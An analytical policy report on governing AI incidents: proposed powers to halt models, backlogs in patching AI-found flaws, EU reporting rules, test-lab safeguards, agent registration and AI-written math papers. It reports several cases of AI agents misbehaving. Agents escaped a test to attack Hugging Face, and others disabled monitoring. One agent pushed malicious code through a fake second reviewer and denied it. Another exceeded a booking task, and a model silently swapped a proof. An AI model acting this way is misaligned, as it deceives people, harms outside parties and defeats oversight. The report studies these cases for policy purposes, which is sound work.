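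The study therefore supports a duty to warn victims more strongly than a duty to file reports with the state. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave. Cases that affect an outside party go on what it calls a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware. Delaying public disclosure makes sense because publishing an unrepaired flaw invites criminals to use it, but that doesn't justify delaying a warning to the victim. OpenAI now promises to tell the affected organisation immediately, and a law could require every developer to do the same.

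### Four powers to halt a model

Two bills in Congress, a draft by Anthropic and the EU's AI Act would each let an authority restrict a model, but they differ on who decides and how serious the situation must be.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. After certain incidents, the secretary of homeland security could order them to use it, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusal. In a press release from Lieu's office, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust AI more if someone can stop it.

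The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic's draft, which it has shared privately with members of Congress, would leave the decision to a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Department of Commerce could ask the judge for an order.

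The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models are already in force. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Power | Who decides | What must have happened | Does it cover internal testing? | Could it have applied to the July attack? |
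|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of homeland security | A listed incident, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | No, if it is structured testing | Doubtful |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of commerce | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Only if the secretary could show a risk that large |
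| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | A near-term risk on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model | It covers use as well as release | Only if Commerce could show the judge a risk that large |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk | Mostly not, before a model is on the market | Only for a released model, and only on the EU market |

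### Testing the powers on Hugging Face

The Kill Switch Act may not cover the attack that prompted it. It applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this problem and adds that the bill targets systems a company offers to third parties, while the research model had no outside users.

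The government could reply that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also took part, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports. It could also argue that the attack took place outside the test, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. But the phrase "other structured testing" has no such condition. Under the bill's definition, a model is out of control when it pursues a goal that its developer did not intend, and the agents were pursuing a good score on OpenAI's benchmark. A court might well decide for OpenAI. Congress could avoid the dispute by ending the exemption as soon as a model reaches a system outside the test.

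The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use, so the secretary of commerce would not have this difficulty, but he would have to show that the agents presented an imminent risk of catastrophe. That claim is plausible because hundreds of agents were attacking real systems with previously unknown flaws, but they were looking for test answers and did little actual damage. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This does not settle the matter, because the test in both the bill and Anthropic's draft is risk, but it leaves an official with little evidence to cite.

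None of these powers could have stopped the July attack, because the agents finished on 13 July and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise its alert until 19 July. The Kill Switch Act would then have given OpenAI up to 15 more days to report, which is a long time for a law about emergencies. An order could only have prevented later escapes, such as the one in September, when OpenAI's agent allegedly kept running for two hours after the company's systems detected the problem.

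A stop order would have been most useful between 5 and 11 July, when OpenAI had seen warnings but nothing had happened to Hugging Face. All three American proposals would have been almost useless then, because no official could have claimed that agents leaving each other messages were about to cause $1 billion in damage. The law also needs to let an official pause a single test for a few days on evidence that its containment has failed.

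### False alarms, abuse and the courts

A smaller power would also reduce the harm from false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches every real break-in and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless runs. On the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, it would have raised 147 alarms, six of them real. An official who shut down a model after each alarm would be wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Mistakes matter much more after a model's release, when hospitals and companies may depend on it and switching it off could do more harm than the agent would have done. The Kill Switch Act therefore directs the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version. Pausing an internal test inconveniences only the developer, so the threshold for stopping a test should be far lower than for withdrawing a product. However, the FRONTIER Act sets the same threshold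 for both, and the Kill Switch Act exempts internal tests.

Emergency powers are also open to abuse. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop a company's work for up to 45 days with a provisional order. During that time, courts could review the order only if the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The secretary would have to send the order to Congress within three days but would not have to publish it. A politically appointed secretary could use such an order to hurt a company that had annoyed the president, or to help one of its rivals.

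An official who can halt any frontier model should have no financial interest in who wins the race to build one. Such conflicts of interest are a realistic concern. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the family of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, influenced his department's decisions on chip exports. Nobody has proved that they did, and the department says it followed proper procedure in the export case that drew the most criticism.

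The bill gives companies some protections. A company could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request, and the government would bear the burden of proof. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and a company could challenge it in court. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could appeal to a federal court immediately, but the order would stay in force in the meantime and have no expiry date.

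Anthropic's draft protects companies best because a system can't be stopped until a judge agrees. Federal judges sometimes issue temporary orders within hours, so this need not be slow. But the judge would need evidence, and in the first hours the developer holds most of it. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in making the power hard to use, since it is one of the companies the power would restrain. Both its draft and the FRONTIER Act would bar other federal agencies from halting a model because of an imminent catastrophe, which makes the one remaining power more important.

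A better compromise would let an official order an immediate halt for about a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Courts can hear urgent cases in a day or two, so a forty-five-day halt without a judge's approval is hard to justify.

### Whether anyone could use the powers

Officials who have the power to stop a system may not use it in time. The US Federal Aviation Administration could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX as soon as a second one crashed in March 2019, less than five months after the first. Although the agency had thousands of safety staff and decades of experience with crashes, it waited three days, by which time China, the European Union and many other countries had already acted.

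No AI authority has anything comparable. The Kill Switch Act would give CISA a new emergency power and 90 days to write rules on shutting down frontier models. CISA has already spent more than four years on the CIRCIA rule. EDUCAUSE's *CISA Announces Town Hall Meetings on CIRCIA Regulations* attributes part of that delay to staff cuts and to a partial shutdown of CISA's parent department, which halted nonessential work earlier in 2026.

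The Department of Commerce has a small centre that tests models by agreement with developers, but the under secretary and the reporting system in the FRONTIER Act do not exist yet. California sends AI reports to an office that mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, and New York's office is new. The European AI Office has more than 100 staff, who also handle research policy and support for industry. Members of a new AI caucus in Congress plan to act as a rapid-response group when systems malfunction, according to Lau and colleagues, but the caucus cannot issue orders.

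Technical access is another weakness. An official can order a shutdown, but the developer's engineers have to carry it out, and the official needs a way to check that every copy has stopped. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve the model and its records after an order and let the department inspect them. An order to the developer would achieve very little for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

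Good contacts and regular drills are cheaper than a new agency and would probably help sooner. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to give the government three named contacts, but it would not require any of them to answer at night. Governments should also give developers a staffed emergency line, so that the next warning does not go to a mailbox that someone checks once a day. The two sides should practice together. For example, an official could call a developer without notice on a Saturday, name a running test, and time how long the company takes to stop it.

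## Security rules and the repair of software flaws

Halting an agent does not repair the software flaw it used to get in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited previously unknown flaws, and anyone else who found them could have used them until the software's makers fixed them. Preventing the next intrusion therefore depends partly on how fast people repair software, and AI now finds flaws much faster than people repair them.

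### From discovery to installation

After someone discovers a possible flaw, a security researcher has to reproduce the problem to confirm it and judge how serious it is. The finder then tells the software's maker privately. The maker writes and tests a repair, known as a patch, and releases it in a new version. Users then have to install that version, and many take weeks or never do.

The private notice is part of a custom called coordinated disclosure. The finder keeps the flaw secret while the maker works on a patch, usually for up to 90 days, and then publishes the flaw whether or not the patch is ready. The deadline gives a slow maker a reason to hurry, and publication lets users protect themselves.

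The custom works best when the maker is a company with paid security staff. But most commercial products also contain open-source components, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Many of the maintainers, who look after these components and decide which changes to accept, are volunteers working in their spare time, and no contract obliges them to repair anything by a given date.

### How far repair has fallen behind

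*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as serious, equal to almost a fifth of the serious Firefox flaws repaired in 2025. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox using a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

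Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations early access to such models to check their own software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers. Openwall (2026) reproduced the early counts from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them.

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
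|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been repaired doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without a known repair tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 650 reports a month and maintainers repaired about 100 flaws a month.

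In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, because most reports were less than 90 days old. That explanation no longer holds, because even if all 629 repairs had been for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports, or 61 per cent, would still have had no known repair more than five months later. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so the true share may be lower. Some reports may also be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

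Outside specialists distrust the numbers for other reasons. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examines the ledger behind Anthropic's dashboard. In September the dashboard showed 421 repairs, but the ledger listed only 202. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical in severity, while the maintainers who rated the same flaws gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the data fishy and objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details. These criticisms are good reasons to doubt how dangerous the flaws are, but they don't suggest that the backlog is smaller. If the ledger was right, maintainers had repaired fewer flaws than Anthropic claimed.

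Flaws also wait in a queue before maintainers hear about them. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the six security firms that check them for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376. The firms confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that maintainers would not bother to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is holding many real ones because it lacks the capacity to report them. Until a flaw is reported, the maintainer can't start work on it and the 90-day period doesn't begin. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. An attacker could also find a flaw independently, and a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws would be worth stealing.

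Companies that repair their own code have done much better. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this largely to the fact that they did not have to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. AI can also draft patches, so the main shortage is people who know a project well enough to judge whether a patch is safe.

### A backlog in numbers

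Suppose two developers maintain a widely used program and together have 40 working days a month for security. Each repair takes two of those days, so they can complete 20 a month. If they receive 60 valid reports a month, the backlog grows by 40 a month and reaches 480 after a year.

Suppose 40 false reports also arrive each month and each takes half a day to reject. Rejecting them takes 20 of the 40 days, which halves the number of repairs.

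| Working days a month | False reports a month | Repairs a month | Open after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 480 |
| 80 | 0 | 40 | 240 |
| 120 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 600 |
| 80 | 40 | 30 | 360 |
| 40 | 80 | 0 | 720 |

With 80 false reports a month, the two developers would repair nothing, so whoever sends the reports has a lot of control over how much gets fixed. If 94 per cent of reports were valid, the rate at which Anthropic's outside firms confirmed its candidates, about four false reports would accompany the 60 valid ones, and the team would make one fewer repair. Garrity recounts that five findings from Mythos about curl, a data transfer tool built into billions of devices, produced one confirmed vulnerability, three false alarms and an ordinary bug. At that rate, 60 valid reports would arrive with 240 others, and rejecting those would take three times as many days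 as the team has. Five findings are too few to generalise from, but they show how much depends on checking reports before sending them.

The example also shows a problem with the 90-day custom. After six weeks the queue holds 60 reports and takes three months to clear. If the team handles reports in order, every later one will miss the deadline, and a finder who published on time would then give attackers a steady supply of unrepaired flaws.

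Repairing the worst flaws first would help, but not enough. If 51 per cent of the 60 reports are serious, the share that maintainers judged serious in the Anthropic cases, about 31 serious flaws arrive each month and the team can repair 20. After a year, about 130 serious flaws would still be open, along with all the less serious ones. Claude's own ratings would barely help the team set priorities, since it rated nine flaws in ten near the top.

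### How disclosure is changing

AI creates reasons both to lengthen and to shorten the waiting period before a flaw is made public. Maintainers need longer because they have more flaws to repair. But secrecy protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, and someone else is more likely to find it as more people get capable models.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) tries to satisfy both. It keeps the 90 days as a default and allows 14 more if the maintainer is close to a repair. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, Anthropic aims for a patch or other protection within seven days. Once a patch exists, the company generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. If a maintainer has not replied after 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.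 It also tries to agree on a pace with any project before sending a large number of reports.

Reporting flaws at an agreed pace is considerate to maintainers, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down. But it doesn't shrink the backlog, because the reports wait in Anthropic's files instead of the maintainers' inboxes. Pacing makes sense for volunteers, but companies that sell software should still have to meet the deadline, because pacing would remove the pressure that made it useful.

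Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting valid flaws, are also under strain. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 and a machine-written report costs $2 to produce. Sending the report is profitable on average if it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of being right, even if a maintainer spends half a day rejecting each wrong one. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, ended its bounty programme after a year in which fewer than one report in 20 had described a real vulnerability. Programmes could instead ask new senders for a small deposit, refunded if the report was made in good faith. This would deter a few honest beginners, but unpaid maintainers' time is in shorter supply than reports.

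Restricted early access gives defenders a head start before similar models become widely available. About 50 organisations took part in Project Glasswing at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. One objection is that this favours large firms, which can fix their products early and advertise that they did. Anthropic partly answers this by scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects at its own expense. Small companies that sell closed-source software are worse off, since they are unlikely to be among the roughly 200 participants and Anthropic examines closed-source code only with authorisation.

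The head start is also much more useful to an organisation that can act on it. Mozilla had the staff to repair 271 flaws, whereas a volunteer with the same list could have repaired few of them. Funding maintainers would therefore do more for fairness than adding partners. Anthropic is supporting Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that will help maintainers to process bug reports. In the worked example, closing the gap would take 80 more working days a month, or about four full-time developers. The companies that run large-scale searches should pay for a good part of that work, because they decide how many reports to send. However, funding can't produce experienced maintainers quickly, because someone new to a project may need months before others trust them with its security.

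### Deadlines for installing repairs

A patch protects only those who install it. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, estimated that in 2023 attackers took an average of five days to exploit a flaw around the release of its patch, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Most of that fall came before AI agents could have contributed much. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, warned in June that AI may shorten this time further but gave no figure.

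Defenders are far slower. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* cites Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, which found that organisations had fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median repair took 43 days.

CISA responded with a binding directive for federal agencies. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) explains that the deadline for repairing each flaw depends on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and whether it would give them control of the system. Agencies have three days to repair flaws with the most dangerous combinations of these factors and two weeks or two months for others, and they can leave the least important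 until their next planned upgrade. According to Paubox, only 1 per cent of the flaws at one large agency needed repair within three days, and 60 per cent could wait for the upgrade.

This is a sensible way to ration scarce staff, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will require matching rules from 7 December. The directive also tells agencies to check, in some situations, whether somebody broke in before the patch. This check matters more as attacks speed up, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. One of the four criteria, whether attackers are already using the flaw, may become less useful over time. Officials learn of such use only after somebody notices an attack, and in most of the 2026 intrusions the victims noticed nothing.

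### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has gone further by placing duties on software makers. Disclosing a flaw had mostly been voluntary (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026, *Get Ready*), but since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents. The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to another device or a network, which McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes as a broad category.

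A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report no later than 14 days after a remedy is available. It files these through the Single Reporting Platform, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the platform passes them to a national response team. That team normally shares the report with its counterparts in other countries, but the European Commission allows it to delay in exceptional cases. Delay can be wise because a report about an unrepaired flaw would be very useful to an attacker who obtained it.

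The duty does not apply to a flaw that nobody has exploited, so most of the thousands that AI has found do not have to be reported. If they all had to be reported within 24 hours, the authorities would face the same backlog as the maintainers. But the Act defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", which raises the same problem with intent as hacking law. If OpenAI's agents attacked another company today through an unknown flaw, the maker of the flawed software could argue that no one involved was malicious, so it had nothing to report. The Commission should say in its guidance that an unauthorised intrusion by an agent counts as active exploitation, whatever its developer intended.

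Some security staff fear that this paperwork will take time away from repairs. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reported just before the launch that companies would have to fill in every form by hand, that the platform would not accept voluntary reports at first, and that its 72-hour counter could show a report as late when it wasn't. Often only the engineer who understands the flaw can complete the form, and she is most needed elsewhere during the first 24 hours. Still, the burden is modest because exploitation is rare. CISA's list of known exploited flaws grew by about 250 in 2025, while researchers published more than 40,000 new flaws. A short first notice would remove most of the remaining burden. Fines also appear to apply only from December 2027, which gives ENISA time to improve the platform.

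The Act's other main duties also start in December 2027 and may matter more for the backlog. Manufacturers will have to keep repairing a product throughout its support period. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes their responsibility as lasting for the product's full operational life. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will also have to tell the maintainer and share the code for any repair it has written. At present a company can fix its own copy without telling the volunteer who maintains the component.

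### The maintainer who said no

Volunteers also protect software by refusing bad changes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, learned how much software security depends on these refusals when one of its tests went wrong in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by various models at a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In ten attempts, agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

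The most serious case involved a public open-source project. According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, the agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of its exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code and created a second account to recommend the change. When somebody warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used the second account to post a supposedly independent review, timed so that the two messages would not look coordinated. The maintainer still refused the change. Another person, who suspected the code, opened it only in an isolated environment.

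Under a long-standing norm in open-source software, maintainers judge a change by whether the code is sound, regardless of how many people vouch for it. That norm held here, and nobody had to work out that the reviewer was an AI agent or who was running it. It needed no new law, and it worked before AISI's own security team discovered the activity from unusual network traffic.

One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would refuse, and AISI thinks the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. In 2024 the same norm failed. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, while other accounts pressed its exhausted volunteer maintainer to share control. He eventually did, and Jia Tan added a back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it almost by accident while investigating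 why some logins took half a second longer than usual.

AISI's agent tried to do something similar in about a day and a half. Another agent could first contribute good repairs for months, at little cost to whoever ran it, and a maintainer with 480 open reports would be grateful for the help. The backlog therefore weakens the norm because maintainers have less time to read each change and find it harder to turn away strangers who offer to help.

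### Rules for test environments

AISI had given its agent open internet access and, with the developers' permission, switched off the filters that block dangerous requests, so the agent did not escape from anything. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising". AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as newer models improved.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. It will also check that every exercise has a legitimate solution, because some of the July instructions wrongly led agents to believe there was none. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so better instructions alone would not have been enough.

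The argument against restricting internet access is that tests become less realistic. A real attacker can use the whole internet, so a model tested without it may look safer than it is. AISI gave this as a reason for allowing access, and it wants its new network controls to keep the tests realistic. It also says the agents needed the internet to download tools, but a list of approved download sites would probably have been enough for that.

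AISI wrote these rules for itself and could relax them under pressure. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing before release, as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. To cover all the known cases, such a law would have to apply to contractors and government testers as well as developers. It should also limit what an agent can reach, because a rule against escapes would not have covered a test in which the agent was deliberately given outside access.

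### Guidance for organisations that use agents

Most organisations will never test a frontier model, but many already give agents access to their email, files and customer records. On 1 May 2026, CISA and the US National Security Agency published joint advice for these organisations with the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers excessive permissions, poor configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected systems, and difficulty establishing who was responsible.

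Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, keep them to low-risk tasks, limit what they can access and have people supervise them. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that each agent should have its own identity, which the organisation's systems check continuously. An agent that logs in with an employee's password leaves records that look like the employee's work, and nobody can cut it off without locking out the employee too.

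In August the Australian agency applied its advice to a case in which a user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treats this as an example of an agent finding a shortcut that its user had not approved. The user could have supervised the agent more closely, but the gym's software should never have let a customer edit the waiting list. The guidance mainly helps organisations control the agents they run, whereas the gym, like Hugging Face and Medicare, had to deal with an agent run by someone else.

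The guidance is voluntary. On 9 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would turn similar ideas into federal standards. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) explains that the standards would show organisations how to keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and runs each one, watch for unusual behaviour and withdraw an agent's access at any time. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the standards would also cover tamper-proof logs. OpenAI has reported that agents inside the company disabled monitoring, and such logs would be valuable if other organisations face similar problems.

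The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have a year to write the standards. The standards would bind federal agencies and their contractors and be voluntary for most others. Federal buying power could make them common anyway, because a company that builds tamper-proof logs for the government will probably sell the same product to other customers. Quick progress is more doubtful. A critic quoted in PYMNTS complains that NIST has responded to agents with "more RFIs [formal requests for information], more listening sessions, more convening." Axios notes that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

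The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox, which could all sell products that meet the standards. That is a reason to watch for rules that reward buying a product over fixing a problem, though it doesn't make the standards bad. An inventory is most useful when someone acts on it, for example by removing an agent that is no longer needed. A company that gives its auditors a perfect inventory but leaves every permission in place will comply without becoming safer.

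### Registering agents

An inventory identifies agents only to the organisation that keeps it. If an agent orders goods from a supplier and never pays, the supplier needs to know whom to sue. Hadfield therefore wants the law to give agents a lasting public identity, as it does companies. Anyone suing a company can look up its registered address and deliver legal papers there, without tracking down the shareholders. A register of agents would name an accountable person or business. If the law later let agents own property and be sued in their own names, the register would also record what they owned.

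Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, and a regulator could revoke that registration, as with Hadfield's proposed register of models. An agent that broke the rules would then lose most of its commercial value almost immediately, wherever its owner was. Private registers could do some of this, but they bind only their members, so they would not help a stranger harmed by an agent.

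Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the closest thing to this in Congress. His office, in *AI AGENT Act*, presents the bill mainly as a way to increase competition. Large online platforms would have to give users' agents access on fair terms, and agents would have to act in their users' interests. In exchange, agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove them for breaking the rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, agents would also have to keep auditable records, and NIST would identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and its user's permission.

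The bill leaves two large gaps. It doesn't address agents that work through the user's own browser and appear to the website as the user, as Perplexity's shopping assistant did in the Amazon case. It also doesn't settle who pays when a properly identified agent makes an expensive mistake, although knowing whose agent it was is necessary for settling the dispute. The Compare the Cloud article *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports a related concern from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, that users often can't see or revoke their agents' permissions.

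Registration would do least against criminals, who won't register their agents. An agent using stolen credentials will also look like their owner. Websites could refuse unregistered agents, but an agent can pretend to be a person, as AISI's did when it invented a second reviewer. To keep such agents out, a website would have to make human visitors prove who they are. That would seriously burden open-source software, where many trusted contributors have never revealed their real names. Jia Tan's case also suggests that a determined attacker would find a way to supply an identity.

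A register would be more useful for accidents, because an honest developer has no reason to hide. Hugging Face spent several days in July not knowing whose agents had attacked it. If developers had to register the network addresses their tests use, along with a telephone number that someone always answers, a victim could find the right company in minutes. This wouldn't catch every case, since one of AISI's agents sent its traffic through a network that conceals its origin. But it would cost little, and only the few organisations that run dangerous tests would have to identify themselves.

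## Research review, credit and responsibility

The maintainer who turned away AISI's agent only had to judge whether the code was sound. Peer review, in which scientists read each other's work before accepting it, relies more heavily on the author. Referees, the experts who read a paper for a journal, send the authors questions, and readers who later find a mistake expect the authors to explain it. In May 2026, for example, three editors of an education journal published an editorial that cited nonexistent articles. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the publisher asked the editors to verify the references, and retracted the editorial in November because their replies did not resolve the problem.

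The custom depends on an author who understands the work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results, which OpenAI says include solutions to hundreds of open problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who would treat such claims as unverified until other people can use the model.

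| Step | What a human author normally does | What happened with the 722 manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Chooses a question and works on it | A model attempted about 4,000 problems |
| Checking | Goes through the argument before submitting it | Software checked some proofs; OpenAI published many others without a full check |
| Publication | Answers the referees' questions | OpenAI posted the files on GitHub, without peer review |
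| Credit | Cites earlier work and claims the rest | The model supplied most of the citations |
| Correction | Explains the error, then repairs or withdraws the paper | OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised 14 |

A proof is equally valid if a machine found it, so producing one does not require a human author. But review, credit and responsibility all assume that somebody knows the argument well enough to defend it.

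### 43,320 hours of reading

If two referees each spent 30 hours on each of the 722 manuscripts, the reviews would take 43,320 hours, or about 25 years of work for one mathematician. The 30 hours are an assumption. A hard proof can take far longer, while a referee who reads several related papers would save some time.

Human authors used to limit this burden without trying to, because someone who has spent a year on a proof has a strong reason to check it before sending it out, and can't send out many. Here the average result took the equivalent of three hours of a chatbot's thinking, while each manuscript would take the two referees 60 hours. The same imbalance overwhelms the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

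Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that experts had found it. OpenAI corrected the record in a day, while the education journal took six months. OpenAI also keeps earlier versions public, so readers can see what changed.

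Most of the 722 manuscripts have had no careful reader yet, so the three withdrawals don't give an error rate. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, and some to contain serious mistakes. A better measure would come from work that experts had read in full. In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but they judged that another, which OpenAI had been confident about, was wrong. Ten problems is a very small sample and the October model is much stronger, so the result is weak evidence about the 722 manuscripts, but it does show that experts need to read even the proofs a developer is confident about.

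Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would help people judge the successes. A model that flags its own failures is much more trustworthy than one that writes a confident proof every time, so that its developer has to pick out the good ones.

### What a Lean proof settles

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Unless Lean has a bug, a complete proof with no added axioms shows that the formal statement is true, so no referee has to follow the argument to be sure. Infobae reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. If referees could skip the same share of the reading, about 25,000 hours of it would remain.

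Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. In Lean's standard library, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. An expert knows these conventions, but a careless translation can produce a statement that is true for a trivial reason. The expert therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, but not the proof, which may run to thousands of lines.

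The proof in the paper may also differ from the one the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it would have believed that the original argument was sound.

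They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's most famous result. In September, OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, and published a Lean proof with the paper. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, but the matching Lean code needs five, so it proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

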